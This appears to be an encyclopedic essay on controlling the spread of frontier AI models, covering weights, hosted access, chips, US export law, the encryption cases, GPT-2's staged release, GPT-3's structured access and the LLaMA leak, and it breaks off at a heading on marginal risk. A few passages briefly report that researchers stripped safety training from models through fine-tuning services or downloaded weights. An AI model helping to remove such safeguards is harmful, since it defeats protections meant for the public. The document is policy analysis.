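# Controlling who gets frontier AI models, training data and expertise

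## What spreads, and where it can be controlled

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model about as capable as the best of its time. A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, train such models. Company policy and law both help determine who else may obtain, use or build on them. A developer may, for example, sell the use of a model but keep its files private. The most important law here is export control, which governs which goods and knowledge may go to foreign countries and foreign nationals. Both policy and law affect diffusion, the spread of a capability from its first developer to other users and developers. *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) describes a dilemma in which careless release can make a dangerous model impossible to recall, while excessive caution concentrates power in a few hands and delays research,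 including safety research.

### Four things to control, and a fifth

Most disputes concern model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the weights and the architecture, the design that fixes how those numbers combine, together make up the entire working model. Anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model without permission. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), which urges governments to preserve their ability to halt AI development, puts the weights of the leading open models at about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

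With hosted access, customers use a model through a website, an app or a programming interface (which lets one program send requests to another). The model stays on the provider's servers, so customers receive its answers but never a copy of the model.

Training data is the text, images and other material from which a model learns. Its value depends on quality as well as quantity. *Background for Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (Cottier, 2022) defines quality by how well the examples suit the abilities a developer wants and by how much they vary. Know-how covers training methods and the people who have mastered them. Some of it can be written down, in forms such as technical papers, training code and configuration settings. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) lists these among the things developers hold back from rivals or from people who might misuse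 them. The rest is skill, which people take with them when they move.

Computing chips are the fifth input, and governments control them mainly for the sake of the other four. Chips are physical objects, and a handful of factories make nearly all the advanced ones, so officials can hope to count them. Barnett estimates that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Chip controls can therefore limit who makes a frontier model, but they hardly limit who runs one whose weights are already in circulation.

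Even the first effect weakens with time. Estimates collected by Barnett imply that better training methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A task that needs 100,000 chips now would need about 1,200 after four years at the low rate, or fewer than 1,700 after one year at the high rate. Buyers can also rent chips in another country. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export-control office of the US Commerce Department, issued a rule to restrict this. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, the rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo.

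Having a model is different from being able to use it, a distinction central to the account of access in *Beyond Release* (2025). Cottier calculated that GPT-3, the language model OpenAI announced in 2020, took up about 350 gigabytes. The best AI chip at the time had 80 gigabytes of memory, so anyone who obtained the file needed at least five of these chips to load it.

### How a capability spreads

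Frontier AI spreads fastest through publication. When a developer posts a model's weights on a public site, anyone with the means to download them can get the model. The developer can decide against publishing, or a government can forbid it, but nobody can undo it afterwards, because copies spread worldwide and last indefinitely, and the developer no longer knows who has one. Papers and training code spread in the same way, but they provide know-how rather than a finished model.

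Hosted access lets customers use a model's capabilities while the model stays with the provider. The provider can refuse a customer, cap the number of requests or close an account, and a government can order it to do so. Hosted access is the most reversible of the routes, but customers keep any text, code or analysis the model has already produced. The provider also does not always know who is using the model because, as Solaiman points out, customers share passwords and screens.

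Theft and leaks spread the weights against the developer's wishes. Stability AI planned to release its image generator Stable Diffusion in stages in 2022, first as a hosted service and then as a download, but the weights leaked twelve days after the hosted version opened. Meta's language model LLaMA leaked in March 2023, and *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) credits the leak with an entire ecosystem of derivative models. Preventing leaks is up to the developer's security staff and everyone with whom the developer has shared the weights. Recovering the weights afterward is almost hopeless. Barnett observes that ordinary training already leaves copies on many chips and in saved checkpoints, so even an honest developer could not prove to a rival state that it had deleted them all. This point holds whether or not one supports the halt Barnett wants.

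Distillation means training one model on the answers of another. A developer can do this without stealing the other model's weights, by sending a hosted model many questions and using the replies as training data. Anthropic has complained that DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories do this to its Claude models. The provider is best placed to stop distillation, by watching for suspicious patterns of use and closing the accounts behind them. However, the provider cannot take back answers already given or control the model trained on them.

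A rival can also re-create a capability independently, either by deliberately replicating a published result or through what Cottier calls multiple discovery, in which two groups arrive at the same idea because both build on the same earlier work. According to Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, the summary of Cottier's case studies, DeepMind had Gopher, a better model than GPT-3, seven months after OpenAI published GPT-3's results. Meta released OPT-175B, a model as good as GPT-3 that outsiders could obtain, after 23 months. The 23-month interval is an early measurement of the lag between a capability's first appearance in a closed model and its appearance in an open-weight one (a model whose weights anyone may download). *Drivers of large language model diffusion* reports that until OPT-175B, organisations mostly obtained the weights of models like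 GPT-3 through their own incremental research, and afterwards mostly through replication combined with open publication. The evidence covers nine models from a period when few organisations could pay for the training, so the intervals are poor guides to later ones.

The GPT-3 dates show the limits of withholding a model. OpenAI could keep its weights private, but it could not stop DeepMind from training Gopher. Only someone who controls the inputs can stop others from re-creating a model, so Barnett's plan for doing this is drastic. It would cap the computing used in any training run, supervise data centres and limit research itself, all under international inspection.

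Hiring is the hardest route to observe. Researchers who change employers take with them the knowledge of which methods worked and which failed. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* argues that breakthroughs rarely stay within one institution or country because researchers move in this way. Employers can restrict them with contracts, and governments with visas and export law, but neither can remove what a person has learned. Barnett sees one advantage for the authorities, because so few people can advance the frontier that their disappearance into a secret programme might attract notice.

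Because the routes are separate, a barrier on one can leave the others open. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), which models the costs and benefits of withholding weights, proposes that future models of this kind assign separate probabilities to leakage, theft, independent development and release by a foreign developer. It also cautions that a shortage of chips, expertise or suitable language coverage can keep people from using a model long after they can download it.

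### From fully closed to fully open

Solaiman arranges the developer's choices along a gradient of six levels. The examples are from 2023 or earlier, but the levels remain in use.

| Level | What outsiders get | What the developer can still see | What it can take back | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or an announcement | All use | Nothing has left | DeepMind's Gopher |
| Staged release | More of the model, or a larger version, at each step | Depends on the form of each step | Steps still to come | OpenAI's GPT-2 |
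| Hosted | Answers through a website or app | Accounts, prompts and answers | Access, at any time | Midjourney |
| Programming interface | Answers inside the customer's own software, sometimes fine-tuning | Accounts, volume and patterns of use | Access, speed or single functions | OpenAI's GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | The weights, but not every other component | At most, who downloaded | No existing copy | Meta's OPT-175B |
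| Fully open | Weights, training data, code and documentation | Very little | No existing copy | EleutherAI's GPT-J |

Staged release is a timetable for moving between the other levels, so it fits awkwardly among them. A developer can also gate a hosted service, a programming interface or a download, which means restricting access to chosen people. Gating works much better on a server than on a file, because a provider can cut off a hosted user who breaks the terms, but a researcher who has downloaded the weights can pass them to a colleague unobserved. Solaiman still counts gated downloads as a useful obstacle.

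Kembery and colleagues object that a single line from closed to open suggests that risks and benefits rise evenly along it. They prefer to ask which part of a model is accessible, to which group of people and for which kind of use. For example, an outside auditor might inspect the weights of a model that the public can only question through a chat window, and no single point on the line describes that arrangement. People can also sometimes use one level of access to learn details reserved for another. OpenAI had not released the sizes of its GPT-3 models, but EleutherAI, a research collective, worked them out by testing the models through the programming interface. Much of the later argument concerns the middle of the range, particularly structured access, a proposal in which the provider hosts the model and can limit, monitor and withdraw particular uses.

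### The terms of US export law

Governments need a legal tool to override a developer's choice, and in the United States the main one has been export control. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises the President to regulate exports, chiefly through the Commerce Department, for reasons of national security and foreign policy, as the Government Accountability Office (GAO) explains in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the detailed rules, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

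Under BIS's *Part 734*, US export regulations cover every item in the United States and every item of US origin anywhere in the world, apart from listed exclusions. Most of these items can still leave the country freely. An exporter needs a licence, the government's permission for a particular export, only where another rule requires one, which depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the intended use.

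The usual place to look is the Commerce Control List, which BIS divides into ten categories, each with five groups, including D for software and E for technology. Each entry has a five-character classification number made up of a digit for the category, a letter for the group and three digits for the entry itself, as BIS's *Classify your item* explains. 4E091 is therefore a technology entry in category 4, computers. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 created that entry for the weights of the most advanced models. Commerce announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. GAO found the rule still in the code a year later, and Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, reported its formal repeal. An item that the regulations cover but no entry describes is labelled EAR99 and usually needs no licence, unless it is going to a forbidden destination, user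 or use.

Under the deemed-export rule, anyone who releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States has exported it to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. Even a conversation can count. If an engineer in San Francisco explains a controlled technique to a colleague from India on a work visa, the law treats the explanation as an export to India. The rule does not cover object code, the form of a program that a machine executes and that people cannot readily read.

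The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) do not cover unclassified technology or software that has been made available to the public without restrictions on its further dissemination, according to eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*. Posting it on an open website counts as making it available. The exceptions are certain encryption software and files that a machine can use directly to produce a gun.

The last instrument, the "is informed" letter, immediately imposes a licence requirement on one company without changing the control list. In the version that covers military intelligence, BIS may notify an exporter individually that specific exports need a licence because of an unacceptable risk of use by the military-intelligence services of China, Russia or other named countries. This version covers any item under the EAR, including EAR99 items, and BIS reviews applications with a presumption of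 denial. Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to sellers of chips and chip-making equipment, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. It does not publish them, though public restrictions often follow. The letters appeal to officials because they take effect quickly. A company that receives one must comply, even though its competitors and customers may not know about it.

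### One model, offered four ways

Suppose that an American company has a single capable model, and that a legal-translation firm in Lisbon wants to use it.

When the model is offered as a chat service, the firm's translators use it in a browser, pasting in a contract and copying out a draft. The company running the service can record each exchange, refuse some requests, replace the model overnight and close the account. If it closes the account, the firm keeps only its finished drafts.

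Through a programming interface, the firm can build the model into its own software and automatically send it thousands of contracts a day. The company then sees mostly accounts and traffic rather than people, and heavy traffic from an honest translation business may look much like an attempt at distillation. The company can slow the firm's requests. It can also retire the model version that the firm's product depends on, and the product will stop working on the date the company chooses.

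Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller, more specific set of examples. The Lisbon firm uploads several thousand of its best translations, and the company uses them to train a version of the model that learns the firm's vocabulary. The firm never holds the weights of this version, which stay on the company's servers. The company can inspect the examples, test the result and delete it. The service also carries a risk for the company. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, cite experiments in which researchers removed safety training through such a service and, more cheaply, from downloaded weights. In their view, a service provider can detect the attempt and revoke access, but a company that has released its weights for download can do neither.

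If the firm downloads the weights to its own machines, it must buy or rent the chips, but it can then work on confidential contracts with no outside connection, retrain the model as it likes, combine it with others and pass the result on. The company no longer sees any of this. If it discovers a dangerous fault, it can publish a corrected version, but the firm can ignore it. The company can sue over a breach of the licence only if it finds out about it. Toh and Jain oppose publishing the weights of frontier models, but accept that open weights for less capable models offer privacy, adaptation to neglected languages and less dependence on a few suppliers. Another benefit for the Lisbon firm is that its software keeps running if the company fails, raises its prices or receives an order from the US government.

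Export law treats the four offers differently. If the company posts the weights for anyone to copy and redistribute, they are exempt from the EAR as published material. If it sends the same file only to the Lisbon firm, it is probably exporting technology and must first check the control list and any letter it has received. The chat service, the programming interface and the fine-tuning service all keep the weights on the company's servers, and whether using them counts as an export came into dispute in June 2026.

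## From encryption code to staged release, 1990s to 2022

In the 1990s, encryption software raised the legal question of whether posting a file on the internet counts as an export. Encryption software scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. US intelligence agencies relied on reading foreign communications and wanted to slow the spread of strong encryption. The State Department licensed encryption as a munition until December 1996, when President Clinton moved non-military encryption to the Commerce Department and its Export Administration Regulations.

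### Encryption code as an export

The US Commerce Department controlled encryption more strictly than other software, according to *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), a ruling by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Encryption software, unlike other software, stayed under export control even after it was made public. Posting an encryption program on a website that foreigners could reach counted as exporting it, unless the person posting it took steps to keep foreigners out. Code on a floppy disk needed an export licence, though the same code printed on paper did not. Officials judged each licence application by whether the export was consistent with national security and foreign policy. They had 90 days to decide or to refer the case to the President, who had no deadline, and applicants could not challenge a refusal in court.

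Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, had devised an encryption method called Snuffle, which he described in an academic paper, in source code and in English instructions. The State Department told him he needed a licence to export any of them, and dropped that requirement for the paper only after he sued. The rules controlled encryption but not one-way hash functions, which reduce data to a short code that nobody can turn back into the original. Bernstein created Snuffle partly to make a political argument, by showing how easily a programmer could build encryption out of a hash function.

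In May 1999 two of the three judges ruled for him. They reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas much as mathematicians use equations, so the licence requirement was a prior restraint, a demand for official permission before speech. US courts rarely accept prior restraints, and this one gave officials unlimited discretion with no firm deadline. The government objected that code, unlike a recipe, can control a machine directly. The majority replied that a text can have a function and still be protected. Judge Nelson dissented, arguing that most people who want encryption code want to run it, and that turning source code into a working program takes a few keystrokes. The majority kept its holding narrow and did not decide whether object code, the machine-readable form, is speech.

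Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. The Commerce Department told him that he could export a printed textbook chapter containing such code, but might need a licence for the electronic version. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, held that the First Amendment protects source code, but that judges should consider what the code does when they weigh the government's reasons for restricting it. National security could outweigh free speech if the government showed that the harm was real and that the rule would reduce it. The court did not decide whether the government had shown this, and sent the case back because Commerce had just changed the rules.

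The change took effect on 14 January 2000. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) let companies sell encryption of any strength to private buyers almost everywhere, in many cases after a technical review. Sales to foreign governments still needed a licence, except for widely available retail products, and restrictions on seven states that Washington accused of supporting terrorism remained. A programmer who published source code that others could use without paying royalties only had to send the bureau a copy or the web address. Foreign employees of American computer companies no longer needed a licence to work on encryption inside the United States, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Announces Streamlined Encryption Export Regulations* (2000).

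Business pressure had much to do with this. Software companies complained, the law firm Reed Smith (2000) reported, that the rules stopped them from exporting even fairly weak encryption that foreign suppliers already offered. The lawsuits may have helped too, because the White House announced the new policy four months after Bernstein's victory. But the Ninth Circuit withdrew its opinion on 30 September 1999 to rehear the case, according to the IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*. As a result, the best-known American ruling that code is speech has no force as precedent. The new rules arrived before the rehearing, and Bernstein challenged those as well. A judge found in July 2003 that he lacked standing, the legal right to bring the case, according to Brausch (2016) in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. The case ended that October, McCullagh (2003) reported, after the Bush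 administration said it would no longer try to enforce parts of the regulations.

### From source code to weights

The encryption cases are a weaker guide to AI weights than they may appear. Both courts relied on the fact that programmers read source code. Nobody reads billions of weights as text, and in that respect they resemble object code, whose status the Ninth Circuit left undecided. A researcher could answer that scientists publish weights for others to study, and that the Sixth Circuit compared source code to a musical score, which most people cannot read either. Lawyers still disagree about whether weights are protected speech.

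In the Bernstein case, the government did not argue that publishing Snuffle would directly and immediately endanger the country. Showing such a danger might justify a prior restraint, and the government would presumably try to show it for a model that could help build a weapon.

Frontier models are also more expensive to reproduce than encryption code. Snuffle's source code filled fewer than four printed pages, and a competent cryptographer abroad could write something similar, whereas a frontier model takes thousands of chips to train. An export rule can therefore delay foreign users of AI until a foreign developer offers an equal model. After that, the rule mainly causes domestic firms to lose customers, which was American software companies' complaint about encryption controls.

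### Early theories of openness in AI

The encryption dispute concerned the state's power to restrict publication, but by the mid-2010s AI researchers were asking whether they should restrict it themselves. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom (2017) distinguished openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals. Bostrom expected more openness to be mostly good for society in the short run, but found the long run harder to judge, partly because the judgment depends on whose welfare counts. People alive today gain if advanced AI arrives while they can still benefit from it, whereas someone who gives equal weight to all future generations has more reason to accept a delay that makes the outcome safer.

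Openness about safety measures and goals seemed good to Bostrom on either view. Openness about code, science and possibly capabilities worried him more because it could make a race closer. Suppose the leading developer is a year ahead of its nearest rival and a safety method would delay it by six months. It can use the method and still finish first, but if publication cuts its lead to two months, it must skip the method or expect to lose.

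This argument holds only if safety takes time or reduces performance, which is not true of every safety measure. It also assumes that the leader would use its lead for safety rather than profit, and that secrecy preserves the lead. *Clopen AI* (Krakovna, 2016), a response to Bostrom's paper before its journal publication, reported disagreement even among AI safety researchers. Krakovna thought people were right to fear concentrating the power to create artificial general intelligence (AI as broadly capable as a person) and to determine its values. For anyone who shares that fear, a shorter lead may be an advantage.

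In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) asked whether publishing research helps the people who would misuse it more than the people trying to stop them. Publication helps attackers who are able to use the knowledge and would not otherwise have had it. A state with its own AI laboratory may gain little because it could work out the method alone, and an amateur may gain little because the paper is too difficult. The people who gain most are in between, in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone". Who falls in that zone depends on what the researcher releases. A new idea helps skilled groups, code helps less skilled ones, and finished weights help those who cannot pay for training.

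Defenders also need an effective remedy that they can distribute at a tolerable cost. Software usually has one, because a company can often patch a flaw within weeks and deliver the patch through automatic updates. Attackers might well have found the flaw anyway, so disclosure does little additional harm. Physical locks can be harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the whole lock system.

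Shevlane and Dafoe thought that many AI risks were more like flaws in locks than flaws in software, which can be patched. Criminals had already used generated speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, and nobody can patch people's reliance on recognising one another by voice. Detecting machine-made content is only a partial answer. The University of Washington team behind Grover, a model built to write fake news for research, found that articles that slipped past a detector were harder to catch in the next round unless the team retrained the detector on many of them. Defenders such as Facebook also employ AI researchers who might have discovered a method even if nobody had published it. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would, on balance, harm security in a significant fraction of cases.

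They acknowledged leaving the other benefits of open science out of the calculation. Their conclusion also depends on misuse being aimed mostly at social habits. When the danger is that a model finds flaws in software, those flaws can be patched, and the older analogy regains some of its force. Their most debatable step is to disregard the common excuse that someone else will soon publish the same thing. They tell researchers to ask instead what decision they would want the whole field to make. That is sensible advice for a profession writing a norm, but a laboratory prevents very little by holding back a result its rivals are about to post, and any one laboratory can undo the others' restraint by publishing.

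### GPT-2, February to November 2019

OpenAI had faced this decision a year earlier with GPT-2, a language model that wrote coherent paragraphs. It trained four versions, ranging from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that make up the weights. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) explain in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that larger versions tended to write more reliably. OpenAI feared that people would use them to produce fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media, so it released the smallest version first.

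| Month (2019) | Version released | What came with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | A research paper and a blog post |
| May | 355 million | Sample text from all four versions, part of the training data and a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | The first edition of the report on social impacts |
| November | 1.5 billion | An updated report |

OpenAI wanted the nine months to give researchers time to study the risks and the public time to become a little more skeptical of what it read. During that period, it gave four outside institutions access to larger versions for research. Its model-sharing contract barred partners from passing the model on or using it commercially. Partners had to report every four weeks and send OpenAI any manuscript for a safety review 30 days before submitting it for publication.

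At Cornell University, Kreps and McCain showed readers fake news stories they had picked by hand from GPT-2's better output. Readers found stories from the 355-million-parameter version credible about 66% of the time. Stories from the two larger versions scored around 75%, much like real *New York Times* articles. When the researchers stopped selecting stories by hand, the gap between the two largest versions was smaller than the gap between the 355- and 774-million ones, which suggests that withholding the largest version gave less protection than withholding the 774-million one. OpenAI's best detector recognised text from the largest version about 95% of the time. A simpler detector's accuracy fell from 88% on the smallest version to 74% on the largest.

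OpenAI also monitored public forums for signs of misuse. It found people discussing misuse, most of them with little technical skill, but no direct misuse, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues concede that this method would miss a capable criminal group or a state, and they knew of several governments that had experimented with the model. The delay may have prevented misuse, or GPT-2 may not have been useful enough to interest criminals, and OpenAI's evidence cannot distinguish between these explanations.

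Outsiders soon began to reproduce GPT-2. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, planned to publish a copy but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, master's students at Brown University, published theirs in August, partly to prove that withholding the model was futile. OpenAI had been largely unable to find out how far such efforts had got. By November it accepted that it could no longer keep the largest version from others through secrecy, because a motivated group could rebuild it from what was already public.

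Gokaslan complained to Shevlane and Dafoe that software researchers often delay publication by only about a month, whereas OpenAI took much longer. Richard Socher, chief scientist at Salesforce, first criticised the delay because, he said, such models were not dangerous. When his own team later released a model in full, he accepted that there were dangers but argued that they made openness more necessary, because researchers needed the tools to build defences.

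Others accepted staged release but disliked the developer's control over it. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral "staged release board" choose who gets early access, since testers who depend on a company's goodwill may hesitate to publish unflattering results. Solaiman observed in 2023 that there was still no standard interval between stages, and that serious research on social effects can take from weeks to years. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposed tying the degree of openness to risk assessment and demonstrated safety.

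### GPT-3 and structured access

In May 2020 OpenAI published a paper on GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. This time it kept the weights and let approved users reach the model through a website and a programming interface. Shevlane (2022) says in *Structured Access* that OpenAI did this for commercial reasons and because it feared mass-produced disinformation. OpenAI considered some uses generally safe, such as extracting keywords, banned others, such as spam, and judged others case by case, such as writing social media posts. Companies needed approval to build products on GPT-3. OpenAI would probably approve a chatbot that answered only mathematics questions, but it wanted to avoid open-ended chatbots. It could monitor traffic and block customers who broke the rules.

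Shevlane made this arrangement into a general proposal. A model is both information that people can copy and a tool they can use. Earlier debates were about which information to publish, but Shevlane thought this question had no good answer for a technology with both harmful and beneficial uses, because people either know too little to use it at all or know enough to use it for anything. Microsoft researchers had this problem with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose replies were sometimes offensive. They published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text, but users could find substitutes online. Shevlane thought GPT-2's staged release had a similar defect, because the smaller versions were worse at everything, harmful or not.

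Structured access lets people use a model without giving them unrestricted access to its weights. Use controls govern who may use the model and for what. Developers can build these into the model or apply them through procedures such as vetting customers, limiting the number of requests and setting different permissions for different groups. Controls on modification and reproduction stop users from removing the use controls or copying the model without them. Both kinds of control work best when the developer hosts the model. Shevlane discusses ways to protect a model on the user's own machine, such as encrypting the weights, but calls this an uphill struggle.

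Developers can keep the file private without shutting out researchers. Shevlane suggests that an outside scientist could send the developer a program that examines the model's inner workings, and the developer could run it and return the results. Small laboratories that cannot afford to host their models safely could use a shared platform, whose expert staff would decide who gets access to which capabilities.

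The obvious objection to this approach is that it gives power to AI companies. Shevlane has two replies. First, governments or independent bodies can set the terms of access, just as governments forbid shops to sell alcohol to children. Second, publishing a model may not distribute power in the way supporters of publication hope. People who download the weights can use them freely but gain no say over how others use them. Some tools, such as workplace surveillance software, also mostly help people who already have authority, since an employee who obtains the software still cannot use it to monitor a manager.

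The surveillance example is well chosen, but it does not settle the question for general-purpose models. A small company or a university can do a great deal with such a model, but under structured access it can lose the model whenever the provider changes its mind. Shevlane's first reply is stronger, but it describes institutions that did not exist in 2022, and until someone creates them, the company controls access. Monitoring also exposes users' work to the provider, and Shevlane leaves the question of privacy largely open. Some products, such as self-driving cars, cannot count on a constant connection to the provider's server. The developer can set quotas to hinder distillation, but it cannot stop another laboratory from training an equivalent model.

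### How GPT-3's capabilities spread anyway

Other laboratories did that, DeepMind within seven months and Meta, with OPT-175B, after 23. According to Cottier's summary for Rethink Priorities, the main obstacle to doing it faster was computing, followed by a shortage of people with experience of training at this scale. Both obstacles shrank over time.

| Cottier's estimates | GPT-3 (2020) | OPT-175B (2022) |
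|---|---|---|
| Computing for the final training run | $12 million | $1.7 million |
| All computing, including failed attempts | $49 million | $6 million |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

The dollar figures are rough, and the 90% range for GPT-3's total, for example, runs from $15 million to $130 million. Better chips explain part of the fall, and Meta could also use published methods and free software that OpenAI did not have. Even so, Cottier was 85% confident that every publicly known model of this class up to 2022 came from an AI research-focused company with more than $10 million, or from a partnership that included one. EleutherAI tried to replicate GPT-3 but failed.

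Google and DeepMind already had the money, chips and engineers, but Cottier argues that they didn't know such a large language model would be so useful until they saw OpenAI's paper. Cottier guesses that without that paper and the related research on scaling, someone else would have made the discovery six months later, with a range of one to 18 months. This gives some support to Bostrom's worry about openness regarding capabilities, since OpenAI helped its closest rivals by announcing what GPT-3 could do, even though it kept the weights to itself. Cottier estimates that OpenAI held back the GPT-3 paper for four months and DeepMind held back its own for nine, in both cases partly to postpone wide access to a powerful model.

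The 23-month lag counts OPT-175B as an open release, although Meta gave its weights only to researchers whose applications it approved, perhaps hundreds to thousands of people. In November 2022, 30 months after GPT-3's publication, Cottier was still 90% confident that no clearly better model was available for anyone to download immediately.

Downloadable models roughly similar to GPT-3 existed by then and were cheap to run. BLOOM, from the research collaboration BigScience, could produce 150 million English words in a day for about $240 of computing, although setting it up might take a capable graduate three months. The same amount of text from OpenAI's interface cost about $4,000 and needed almost no skill. Cottier concluded that efforts to limit the spread of such models should focus on their development, which was expensive, rather than on their use.

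## The dispute over downloadable weights, 2023 and 2024

By March 2023, a Meta language model that matched or beat GPT-3 on standard tests was circulating freely, although the company had intended it only for approved researchers.

### The LLaMA leak

Few researchers could study large language models, because running one took so much computing. Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), posted on 24 February, offered a family of smaller models to make such research easier. The largest had 65 billion parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. Researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry could apply for the weights, and Meta decided each application separately. The licence forbade commercial use.

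About a week later, someone posted a download link on 4chan, an anonymous message board, and copies soon spread through file-sharing networks, according to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*. Meta acknowledged that some people had tried to bypass its approval process, but defended the release as a balance between responsibility and openness. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, thought the release combined the drawbacks of open and closed access, because the model was still fairly closed to the general public but available to any malicious person who looked for it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which keeps its own weights private, worried that Meta was using open access to stand out from its competitors and that others would follow.

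In June two senators, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. In the letter, published by the US Senate (2023), they granted that open models help outsiders find flaws and keep a few corporations from dominating the field. But they complained that Meta should have foreseen the leak and seemed to have made no meaningful assessment of the risk. For example, when asked to write a note from someone posing as a son in need of money, OpenAI's ChatGPT refused and LLaMA complied. The senators also asked whether Meta had considered hosting the model for researchers instead of sending them the file.

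That last question concerned the plan's weakness, because one careless or disobedient recipient of the file could undo the vetting of all the others.

### Open weights as a policy

Meta responded by dropping the vetting. On 18 July 2023 it released Llama 2 free for research and commercial use, with Microsoft as its preferred partner (Meta, 2023). Meta reported more than 100,000 requests for access to the first model. It argued that openness was safer because thousands of outside developers would test the models and help fix the problems they found. Meta had hired outside testers to attack the new model before release, and it published a policy listing prohibited uses.

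The licence still required any organisation with more than 700 million monthly users at the time of release to ask Meta for permission, Fortune (2023) reported, and barred everyone from using Llama 2 to improve a competing language model. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, objected to Meta calling Llama 2 open source, and "open-weight" is the more accurate term.

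Meta also had commercial reasons for the policy. A company can easily bring outsiders' improvements to its model into its own products, and the people who make them are obvious candidates to hire. Other developers took similar approaches. The French company Mistral released its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent, the type of file-sharing network that had also spread the leaked LLaMA.

Meta's commitment to releasing weights was always conditional. Zuckerberg said the company would stop if a model's abilities changed in a way that made release irresponsible, but he gave no test for recognising such a change. Meta later turned towards closed models, then partly reversed course. In October 2026 it published the weights of an 816-billion-parameter model, which it described in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) as built for coding and agentic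 work. Chen (2026), in *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*, reported Meta's statement that the model met the thresholds of its internal risk framework. Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, noted that Meta kept a more advanced system, Muse Wonder, to itself.

### The case for withholding the most capable models

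Seger, Dreksler and colleagues made the fullest argument against Meta's policy in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023). They argued that some models likely to appear soon would be too dangerous to publish, at least at first, because they could help people build biological or chemical weapons or attack critical infrastructure. They did not object to Llama 2, and they accepted that publishing AI models had so far done more good than harm.

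Supporters of restricting downloadable weights start from the fact that nobody can undo publication. Anyone who has the weights can remove the model's safeguards or train it further, so a developer's safety tests describe the model on the day of release and may not describe later versions made by others.

Computing costs give limited protection against misuse because running a model costs far less than training it. Seger and colleagues estimated that Meta spent between $1.7 million and $3.4 million on computing to train the largest Llama 2 model, while answering a 750-word prompt cost between 0.2 and 6 cents. Large-scale misuse, such as flooding a social network with propaganda, would still take a lot of computing, but an attacker looking for a way into a power grid may need only one good answer.

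The usual reply is that openness helps defenders more than attackers, as it often does with ordinary software. Shevlane and Dafoe had already doubted that this would hold for AI, and Seger and colleagues add that users have less incentive to install safety updates. People update ordinary software because the update protects them or makes the program work better. A safety update to an AI model often removes an ability, so users who want that ability have reason to keep the old version. Even users willing to update may never learn that a product they rely on contains an outdated model.

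Opponents of releasing weights also argue that society can get most of the benefits of openness in other ways. Developers could give independent auditors privileged access to a closed model and pay people who report dangerous behaviour. A trusted operator could run a drug-discovery model and make the medicines available to everyone who needs them, so a hospital would not need the weights to benefit from the drugs.

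Seger and colleagues also doubt that open weights "democratise" AI, a word they think covers four different aims. Publishing weights helps more people to develop AI and to use it. It spreads the profits somewhat, though large companies still own most of the computing power. It does least to give the public a say in how AI is governed, and the public has no part in a company's decision to publish. To give the public that say, they favour citizens' assemblies, oversight boards and regulation by elected governments.

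The argument about irreversibility is sound, and nobody in the dispute seriously contested it. The proposed substitutes are weaker. An auditor with privileged access depends on the company that grants it, unlike a researcher with a downloaded model. Most of the democratic bodies that Seger and colleagues describe were pilots or proposals. Their case also rests on a forecast. They advised developers to assume that the next generation of models might be capable of extreme harm, and cited Anthropic's view that the effect of language models on biological misuse was probably small in 2023 but could become serious within two or three years.

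### Marginal risk

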